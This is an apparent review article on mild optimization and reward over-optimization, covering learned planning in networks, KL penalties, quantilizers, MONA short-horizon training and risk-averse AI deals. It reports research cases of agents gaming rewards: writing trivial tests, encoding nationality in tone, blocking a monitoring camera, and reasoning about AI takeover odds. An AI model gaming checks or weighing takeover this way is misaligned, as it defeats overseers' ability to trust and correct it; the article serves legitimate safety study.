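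This is the kind of internal maximizing step that Yudkowsky had in mind, and no programmer put it there. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agents with learned optimization exist. But the search is weak. It compares a few routes on a small board and generally settles on whichever connects to a target first. Its internal values also differ slightly from the training reward, though the difference is harmless in this game. The reward subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the values don't record a path's length.

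An earlier paper from the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that the stored plan predicts moves about 50 steps ahead. The network does a fixed amount of computation per move, but the paper also found that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more computation before it commits to a push, and that training rewards this. The limit on computation per move therefore didn't limit the network's total computation on a level.

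### Do language models plan ahead?

The evidence for language models is more mixed. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model wrote the second line, its internal activity represented the word "rabbit". Altering such activity changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence for a limited form of planning.

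Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both produces that word and shapes the text before it. In one test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", and it needs to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably, and suppressing its representation of "accountant" made it worse at choosing "an".

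The models planned much less in couplets. Editing the rhyme at the end of the first line led the larger models to end the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the models did little to prepare for the new rhyme, since the words in between did not make it any easier to reach.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that information readable from a model's activity may not affect its output. Ma and Rui studied couplets in three model families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in any other model, because those models kept drawing on the word they had to rhyme with.

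Estimates of how far ahead a model plans need the same caution. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that in two models, information about future tokens decreased sharply with distance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the range depends on the task. Neither result by itself shows that the models use the information.

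In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models named several related animals, such as sea creatures, and then switched to another group. In the four models where the researchers could track the most active concepts, a switch became more likely as fewer of those concepts were unnamed animals from the current group. Editing the models' activations made switches more or less frequent. This looks like a memory search with a stopping rule that moves on when a group is running low, before exhausting it.

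Future networks may be able to search much further ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a form of graph search from suitable worked examples. A transformer with *k* layers can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, which is 5 steps for 5 layers and 129 for 10. The proof doesn't show that training has produced this ability in commercial models.

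### What if there is no single search?

The opposing view is that trained networks mostly run many shallow rules. If so, a designer would have no internal step at which to replace the top-ranked option with a random good one.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used rewards to train three small language models to play tic-tac-toe. The trained models chose the best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 8% for untrained models that had to use the same answer format. But training mainly made the models' internal activity reflect how far the game had progressed, which was already plain from the prompt. Probes identified strategic situations, such as the need to block an opponent, no better after training than before. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the best model chose the corresponding move barely half the time.

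This is weak evidence about larger systems. Hubinger and colleagues had used tic-tac-toe as their example of a game that simple rules can solve, so a model can learn to play it without learning to search. Nagar and Tan also measured activity only at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed any search in the reasoning that the models wrote afterward. Hanna and Ameisen's results support the view more strongly. The models they studied used different mechanisms for different tasks, and they describe the models' planning abilities as "piecemeal".

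If this view is right, Yudkowsky's rule about inner steps would apply to little in a trained network. The network could still be dangerous, because training can select a set of rules whose combined output is extreme. Designers would have to make the training or the output mild instead.

Experiments that edit the selection step itself could help settle the question. Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections through which one Sokoban route suppresses another, and both routes stayed active. Researchers could go further and make the network choose at random among its good routes, then check whether it still solves the levels. If a similar edit made a large model milder and left its abilities mostly intact, internal mildness would be practical. If no such edit had a broad effect, that would favor the view that there are many separate rules.

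Unfamiliar problems are another way to test whether a network is searching, since a search should carry over to them better than memorized rules do. The Sokoban network trained only on 10 × 10 boards. After the researchers made the connections that extend its paths 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

Researchers could also compare the same language model before and after reinforcement learning. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that it creates more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own earlier mistakes, whereas pretraining always supplies the correct text. They also note that detailed studies of mechanisms in open models with more than 8 billion parameters are still rare.

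## Does keeping a language model close to its starting point prevent over-optimization?

Designers who can't control a network's internal steps can still limit how far training moves the network as a whole. They usually do this by penalizing a language model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports that every cutting-edge language model of the time was trained with such a penalty. This makes the penalty the closest thing to mild optimization that developers have used on a large scale.

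### How the penalty works

The standard recipe, which Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a language model that has learned to imitate example answers. People compare two of its answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

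1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The reward model is the proxy, and what people really want is the true goal. To keep the language model where the reward model is reliable, developers have it maximize:

average reward − β · D(new model ‖ starting model)

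β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this training pushes the model toward a distribution in which each answer *y* has its starting probability multiplied by e^(r(*y*)/β), with the results rescaled to add up to 1. Best-of-*n* sampling selects for high scores from the same reward model without changing the language model.

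A quantilizer also starts from a trusted distribution, but it limits a different quantity. Suppose a model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and that one answer in a million contains a string of symbols that the reward model mistakenly scores at 20.

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Penalty with β = 2 | Penalty with β = 1 | Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 |
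|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 90% | 83.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Good | 2 | 10% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 99.99% |
| Misread | 20 | 0.0001% | 1.2% | 99.3% | 0.01% |

Halving the penalty's weight, β, changes the misread answer from rare to nearly certain, because a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty. The quantilizer never makes that answer more than 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model, however high the answer scores.

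Developers can replace the penalty on KL divergence from the starting model with a fixed limit of, say, 10 nats. But KL divergence is an average over answers, so one rare answer can still become far more likely. Clipping the reward while keeping the penalty limits how much more likely any answer can become. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the optimal model under a penalty of weight β gives no answer more than e^(1/β) times its original probability, or about 22,000 times for β = 0.1.

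### True reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as a language model moves away from its starting point. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and then optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each one.

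The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* as fitted constants, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-*n*: *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b*·ln *d*)

The first curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at *d* = *a*/*b*, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if the model does best at 2 nats, it is no better at 8 nats than it was at the start. The second curve declines more slowly, returning to its starting level when the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. They chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

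Larger reward models and more training data both allowed more optimization before true performance fell, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization, but its performance peaked at almost the same divergence from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model's divergence from its starting point raised the proxy score at any given divergence, but not the gold score. The penalty limited how far the model diverged, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. They warned that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings.

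The paper's formula also suggests a remedy. If developers collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model *k* times along the way, the final gold score rises by *b*·*d*·ln *k*. This assumes the constants stay the same in every round, which the paper did not test.

Later work showed that over-optimization also occurs in "direct" methods, which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of true reward. Correcting the objective for answer length did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

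### A large reward at almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small divergence from the starting model guarantees little when the reward has a heavy tail. If S(*t*) is the probability that the starting model's answer scores above *t*, the tail is heavy when, for every positive number *a*, S(*t*) exceeds e^(−*at*) once *t* is large enough. Power laws have heavy tails, unlike normal distributions.

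The proof constructs a model that cheats rarely but on an enormous scale. We shift the scores so that the starting average is 0, and choose any target *c* for the new average.

1. Pick a large threshold *t*. Raise the total probability of answers that score above *t* from S(*t*) to *c*/*t*. Scale the other answers down to make room, and keep the proportions within each group as they were.
2. The answers above *t* contribute more than (*c*/*t*)·*t* = *c* to the new average. The other answers contribute almost nothing, because their own average approaches 0 as *t* grows. The new average is therefore at least about *c*.
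3. Within each group, every answer's probability has changed by the same factor. The divergence from the starting model therefore has only two terms: (1 − *c*/*t*)·ln[(1 − *c*/*t*)/(1 − S(*t*))] + (*c*/*t*)·ln[(*c*/*t*)/S(*t*)].
4. As *t* grows, the first term goes to 0, because 1 − *c*/*t* and 1 − S(*t*) both approach 1. The second term is less than (*c*/*t*)·ln(1/S(*t*)), because *c*/*t* is less than 1.
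5. Because the tail is heavy, ln(1/S(*t*)) is eventually less than *at*. The second term is then less than (*c*/*t*)·*at* = *ac*. Since *a* can be as small as one likes, the divergence goes to 0.

With a light tail, the last step fails. If S(*t*) = e^(−*t*), the second term approaches *c*, so raising the average reward requires moving the model a non-negligible distance from its starting point. The table below shows the construction for a power law, S(*t*) = 1/*t*³, with *c* = 10. The average reward rises by about 15 in every row.

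| Threshold *t* | Chance of a score above *t*, before | After | Times as likely | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 100,000 | 1.06 nats |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 1 billion | 0.02 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 10 trillion | 0.0003 nats |

The likelihood ratio grows without bound even as the KL divergence goes to zero, so a KL limit does not cap the ratio as a quantilizer does. If the true value of answers has a light tail, its average also returns to the starting level as the divergence vanishes, and the model can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training.

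The theorem shows that such models exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for adversarial text found only modest scores on extremely improbable strings. A model that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain 0.03 points of reward, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats from its starting point.

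They also prove that when tails are light, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit, provided that the error in the reward is independent of the true value and the true value has no upper limit. Under independence, multiplying an answer's probability by e^(r/β) favors high true value and high error separately, so favoring one doesn't weaken the selection for the other.

But Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, and if their reward models also had light tails, the errors must not have been independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with large errors do tend to be worse. Heavy tails are then one cause of over-optimization, but probably not the cause of the 2022 curves. Clipping the reward prevents the over-optimization that heavy tails cause, but it can create another error. For example, a trading program with clipped rewards would be penalized no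 more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Close to a prediction of people, not to people

The starting model is only a prediction of what people would write. Training reduces the divergence of people from the starting model, and the penalty limits the divergence of the new model from the starting model, but neither limits the new model's divergence from people. If people never do a certain thing and the starting model gives it a 1% chance, a new model identical to the starting model incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from people is infinite.

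Cohen and colleagues show that more data does surprisingly little to fix this, at least for an ideal predictor. Their predictor treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits human behavior so far, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever maximizes the reward.

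If the extra instructions take 60 bits, the predictor must give the second program at least 2⁻⁶⁰ times the weight of the first. Past data can't lower that ratio, because the two programs have made the same predictions so far. An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to maximizing while adding at most 60 bits, or about 42 nats, to its total KL divergence from the predictor, however long it then acts and however well the people behaved. If a model is allowed 0.01 nats per token, its allowance adds up to 42 nats in about 4,200 tokens.

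More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real predictor works this way, so they also ran an experiment. One copy of the language model Mixtral played a student, and a second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from ordinary Mixtral over a conversation to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

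The teacher learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, apparently more than the teacher could expect from talking. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the one trained with a budget of 10 nats 85% of the time, and over the one with 20 nats 89% of the time.

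A divergence budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Lengthening the conversations under the same total budget did not weaken the effect, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to count total divergence rather than divergence per token. The experiment supports the claim that a model can reach simple, inhuman behavior with little divergence from a predictor. It does not confirm the theory's further claim that near-maximal reward comes from simple behavior, since silence was simple for other reasons.

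One proposed fix is to replace the starting point with a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the set includes a correct model of the demonstrator, any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. Such a policy also gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take. Nobody yet knows how to build a pessimistic imitator efficiently enough for practical use.

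None of this makes KL divergence a worse choice than the other common measures. Total variation distance, for example, roughly measures how much probability has moved. Cohen and colleagues prove that if designers limit it instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward, even when the starting point is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

### How far should training go?

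If the penalty works mainly as a way of stopping early, developers need to know when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as:

√(min{ln M, K})

Beyond about ln M nats, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimization doesn't help because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root by only 40%.

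They checked the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true reward and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the peak true reward under best-of-*n* followed √(ln M) almost exactly (R² = 0.992). But they used the true reward to find each peak, and a developer would not have it.

The theory may also understate the harm from over-optimization, because it assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, so an answer that no comparison covers is average in expectation. Under these assumptions, exceeding the budget wastes effort but does no harm. A budget of ln M nats therefore marks where optimization stops being useful, and Aouad and colleagues don't show that optimization is safe up to that point. They also describe work by Karwowski and colleagues (2024), who explain the turning point geometrically: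 it occurs when training reaches a boundary of possible behavior where the proxy and the true reward diverge.

### Hedging, pessimism and other penalties

One group of remedies selects less strongly for the top-scoring sample. In soft best-of-*n*, the model draws *n* answers and picks one at random, with probability rising exponentially with its score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, provide an algorithm that sets how strongly the choice favors high scores. They tested it on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, using a proxy that was correct except among the top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Once *n* reached about 50, soft best-of-*n* earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*.

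The algorithm needs true scores for a sample of answers, so it uses good judgments efficiently but does not replace them. It also relies on a theorem that is too strong as stated, which says that true reward has at most one turning point as *n* grows. For example, let *u* be an answer's percentile on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and let its true reward be *u* − 0.6*u*⁵ + 0.08*u*⁵⁰. Under best-of-*n*, the average true reward rises from 0.40 at *n* = 1 to 0.54 near *n* = 5, falls to 0.47 near *n* = 97, and then rises again toward 0.48. An algorithm that looks for a single flat point on this curve could settle on the local minimum at *n* = 97.

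Pessimistic methods lower the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and they subtract the error from the reward. They sample up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best sample size and at 512 samples.

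| How the answer is chosen | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus error | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Smallest error, ignoring reward | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Pessimism removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the only set the small network had trained on. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical-looking answer worked best. This is good evidence for staying close to ordinary answers, but it also suggests that this reward model was little help on unfamiliar problems. An earlier method keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original. Yu and colleagues criticize it as too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers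 equally.

Other researchers would replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which averages the likelihood ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

In the power-law example, as the threshold rises from 100 to 10,000 to 1,000,000, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero, but the chi-squared divergence grows from about 10,000 to 1 million to 100 million. A limit on chi-squared divergence would rule these models out. Such a limit prevents the average of any quantity from moving by more than √χ² standard deviations, so it works even for heavy-tailed quantities, as long as their standard deviation is finite.

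Limiting a model's chi-squared divergence from its starting point comes closer to a quantilizer's guarantee but doesn't match it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 99 and makes no answer more than 100 times as likely. A model with a divergence limit of about 100 could still raise a single one-in-a-million answer to 1%, which makes it 10,000 times as likely.

Some remedies change the training updates. Ono and colleagues give less weight to an answer when a small change in the reward model would reverse whether training encourages or discourages it. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train a model briefly on clean examples and identify the main directions in which its parameters move. They then restrict reinforcement learning updates to those directions.

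A preliminary study used mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt and a KL penalty with a very small β of 0.001. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, true reward peaked at 0.505 and fell to 0 by the end of the second pass through the data. With the study's restriction, it was still between 0.51 and 0.53 at that point. The result shows that a KL penalty this small can fail completely, but leaves open whether a larger β would have prevented the collapse.

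### Does optimization need a limit fixed in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, think that developers of general-purpose AI should not rely on finding the turning point. They argue that any training objective differs from what its developers intend, because nobody can write down human preferences completely, and that the trained model differs from the objective too, because its size, data and training time are finite. Whether strong optimization makes these gaps harmful depends, in their view, on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of the true goal. They conclude that developers cannot locate the turning point in advance, because nobody can know those tails without expressing the true goal mathematically, which nobody can do.

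A capable agent past that point might also resist correction, which would make the mistake permanent. Maier and colleagues conclude that optimization needs a "principled limit". They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it cannot optimize further.

The premise about tails is sound, since ordinary testing reveals little about events as rare as those in Kwa and colleagues' construction. The inference from that premise to harm as the "plausible default" is weaker. It relies on the many ways an error could grow rather than on measurements, and measurements of reward models so far mostly suggest light tails.

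The reason for the proposed limit is that developers don't know where the breaking point lies, but without knowing that, they also can't tell whether a safety margin is adequate. Maier and colleagues don't say how to set the margin. By their own analysis, a smaller model and a shorter training run also increase two of the errors that separate a system from its objective.

The best reply to them is that developers needn't know the breaking point in advance if they can detect it as it approaches. They can set aside human judgments not used to train the reward model, check the language model against them at intervals, and stop when the held-out score levels off. There is reason to expect this to work, because the curves in the 2022 experiments were predictable, peaked at almost the same point for a larger language model, and fell gradually. Aouad and colleagues also give a rough limit that depends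 only on the amount of data. If developers stop a little late on such a curve, they lose a little quality and can go back to an earlier copy of the model.

This reply is convincing for harms that are common, visible and reversible. The evidence for it comes mostly from experiments that used one reward model in place of human judgment. Gao and colleagues note that real raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and the same raters would repeat that mistake in a held-out check.

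Rare harms are a harder case, because a check of ordinary size will usually miss them and the average quality will look normal. This hardly matters if the rare bad answer is merely useless. But if a single answer could do irreversible damage, a curve fitted to averages is unsuitable, and a limit on how much more likely any one answer can become is worth the lost performance. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to know where over-optimization begins, but it only works if the harmful answer is already rare enough in the starting distribution.

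## How has the problem been restated for trained AI agents?

The early proposals assumed that a designer writes the agent's decision rule. A satisficer, for example, stops at a threshold that a programmer set. A language-model agent is a trained network that works through a task by calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its decision rule comes from training instead of a designer, and selection for high scores can happen in three places.

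| Where | What does the selecting | Possible limit | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | A program that reinforces whatever scored well | A KL penalty, or stopping early | A hard search among the finished model's outputs |
| At run time | Software that runs many attempts or many agents and keeps the best result | A cap on attempts, agents or tokens | Extreme plans that training has already made common |
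| Inside the network | Any search the network has learned to run | None that developers can yet set directly | Selection in the other two places |

Selecting among a trained model's outputs can undo a limit on its training, even when that limit works as intended. Suppose the limit ensures that the model proposes a harmful plan, which would score higher than any other, only one time in 10,000. If a company then runs 10,000 copies of the agent on the same task and carries out the plan with the highest score, the chance that at least one copy proposes the harmful plan is about 63%. Allowing only one attempt would bring the risk back down to one in 10,000, but it wouldn't help if training had made the harmful plan the model's usual answer.

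### Limits on amount, certainty and horizon

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's long plan for making advanced AI safe, has a short section on "limited optimization". The plan groups this with other designs that may give up some performance for safety. These designs are meant to stop an agent from gaming its reward even when its developers can't detect the gaming. The section covers limits on how much the agent optimizes, how certain it is and how far ahead it plans.

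Satisficers and quantilizers limit how much an agent optimizes. Shah and colleagues don't expect the benefits of this to justify the drawbacks, because it restricts the agent's planning and execution everywhere, not just where the reward is wrong. They don't measure the drawbacks, but their judgment still matters because it shows a leading developer setting aside the original form of mild optimization.

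A limit on certainty makes the agent act as if it knew less than it does. Minimax regret is one such rule. Suppose an agent has to choose between two paints for a car. In dry weather, paint A scores 10 and paint B scores 8. In rain, A scores 0 and B scores 7. An agent that gives rain a 10% chance and maximizes its expected score picks A, which has an expected score of 9, compared with 7.9 for B. Regret is the gap between the score an agent gets and the best score it could have had in the same weather. The worst regret is 7 for A, in rain, and 2 for B, in dry weather, so an agent that minimizes its worst regret picks B.

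The rule guards against overconfidence, but only about possibilities that somebody has listed. The agent still searches as hard as it can for the plan with the least regret. Shah and colleagues expect the purest forms of such rules to reduce performance a lot, though they think researchers may be able to lessen that loss.

A limit on the planning horizon stops training from rewarding an action for what happens much later. This limit applies during training, whereas Shah and colleagues define limited optimization as a limit on what a system does at run time. The finished agent may still plan further ahead.

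They write that most of these approaches remain untested in frontier AI systems, and name short-horizon training with approval feedback as the exception. Calling it an exception is generous, because the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the smaller models in its family, on two-step tasks.

### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the short-horizon method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to the reward it earns immediately plus the rewards that follow:

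r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's approval:

r₁ + approval

Training then works as follows.

1. The developers divide the job into steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate.
2. The agent takes a step.
3. The overseer, which can be a person or another model, scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the job, without seeing what comes of it.
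4. The training program reinforces the step according to the immediate reward and the approval. Nothing that happens in later steps changes this score.

Suppose an agent painting a car orders security cameras early in the job, and the footage later helps it pass a check on the paint. Ordinary training would reinforce the order because of the later reward. MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer thought cameras were a sensible purchase for the job. The overseer doesn't need to foresee how the agent might misuse them.

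Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, with the same rewards for both in the two language-model tasks.

| Task | What ordinary training taught the agent | What MONA taught the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass | To write more useful tests and better code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | To hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | To decide without using nationality |
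| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

In the programming task, the ordinarily trained agent had the higher measured score but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, although a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In one example, the agent described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

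The monitor made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its reward, so that mentioning nationality increased the agent's reward, but the agent still hid nationality. They suspect the model already tended not to mention it before this training began.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures for the camera task, from data that Google DeepMind released. In the neural-network version, an agent given ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of runs. The agent trained with MONA never did this, and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

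Approval has to reflect whether a step looks good to the overseer, not whether it worked. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval score. The cheating came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy.

### What the short horizon costs

An agent trained this way earns less measured reward than an ordinarily trained one, almost by definition. It won't learn strategies that its overseer can't understand, whether harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder and recognized only after the game that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. An agent trained with MONA can still exceed human ability, since people can often recognize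 a good step that they wouldn't have thought of. However, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems.

Good approval is also hard to automate. Heath replaced the perfect approval signal in the camera task with a simple learned classifier. The best agent never cheated but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The absence of cheating therefore doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

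Developers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. In a simpler version of the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues found that a longer horizon made cheating more likely, but that the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when approval was noisier. The horizon is therefore a rough mildness parameter, though it limits how far ahead training optimizes rather than how hard. MONA still trains the agent to take whichever step scores highest, so it can't prevent an exploit that fits into a single step. For example, an agent could write code that recognizes the expected tests and prints the expected answers. The command that paints ten million cars is also a single step, and only the overseer's disapproval would discourage it.

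Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of incentives, that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, gains nothing by influencing later states and rewards. But removing this incentive does not guarantee how the agent will behave, because the training may not remove an existing disposition to set up exploits over several steps.

### Can learned approval cover mildness?

MONA partly follows an idea from Paul Christiano, who argued in a 2016 comment on Arbital that learning could handle most of the problems on Yudkowsky's list. He described an AI that treats "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which steps the user would approve. Approval would depend on how well a step gets cars painted and on the user's other concerns. Such an AI might need no separate theory of mildness, because a user who thought hiring a guard was excessive would disapprove of that step.

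Christiano gave several reasons to start this way. Treating a vague philosophical problem as a learning problem makes it a precise technical one. Hand-written solutions have a poor record against learned ones, so he expected that agents should learn even how to reason about probability. Researchers can also leave problems that better learning systems may solve for later, and work on those that learning can't address.

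The MONA experiments give this position some support. The agents didn't learn the exploits, even though the overseers had no definition of excessive optimization and didn't penalize them. But the agent still maximizes approval, and how to keep it from doing so excessively remains an open question. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to manipulate the source of approval, for instance by persuading a human rater that a step will turn out well.

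### Restraint as part of a model's character

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave and train the models on those descriptions. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If an obstacle such as a denied permission blocks a task, Anthropic would rather Claude report that it sees no way to do the task as specified than get around a safeguard.

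The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires agents to work within an agreed scope. The scope covers which subgoals an agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must ask for approval. It also includes a time or condition after which the agent stops unless people approve further work.

These norms resemble the original aim of mild optimization, but they contain no measure of how hard an agent may search, and a trained agent follows them only as far as training instills them. The agent also has to judge whether an action is destructive or outside its scope, and that judgment can be wrong.

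### Agents that avoid gambles

Another proposal is to give agents a particular attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, recommends training AIs so that each additional unit of money or computing power is worth less to them than the last. Their suggested utility function for wealth *w* is:

u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

The parameter α sets how risk-averse the agent is. With *w* in dollars and α = 0.01, the agent prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because their expected utilities are 0.33 and 0.32. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as the agent gets richer.

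The purpose is to make rebellion unattractive to an AI with the wrong goals. Suppose such an AI thinks that a takeover would succeed half the time and leave it with nothing otherwise. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe to cooperate. With the function above, even unlimited wealth is worth only 1, so the takeover is worth 0.5. If the AI gives a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, an offer of *x* dollars is worth enough when:

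0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

This holds once *x* reaches about $394. A wage of about 10 cents a day would be worth that much if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. If the AI were 60% confident of being paid, about $180 would be enough.

No payment works if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be in this position, and hopes to make deals with less powerful ones first. Too much risk aversion can also lead an agent to steal small amounts. With α = 1, the agent would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

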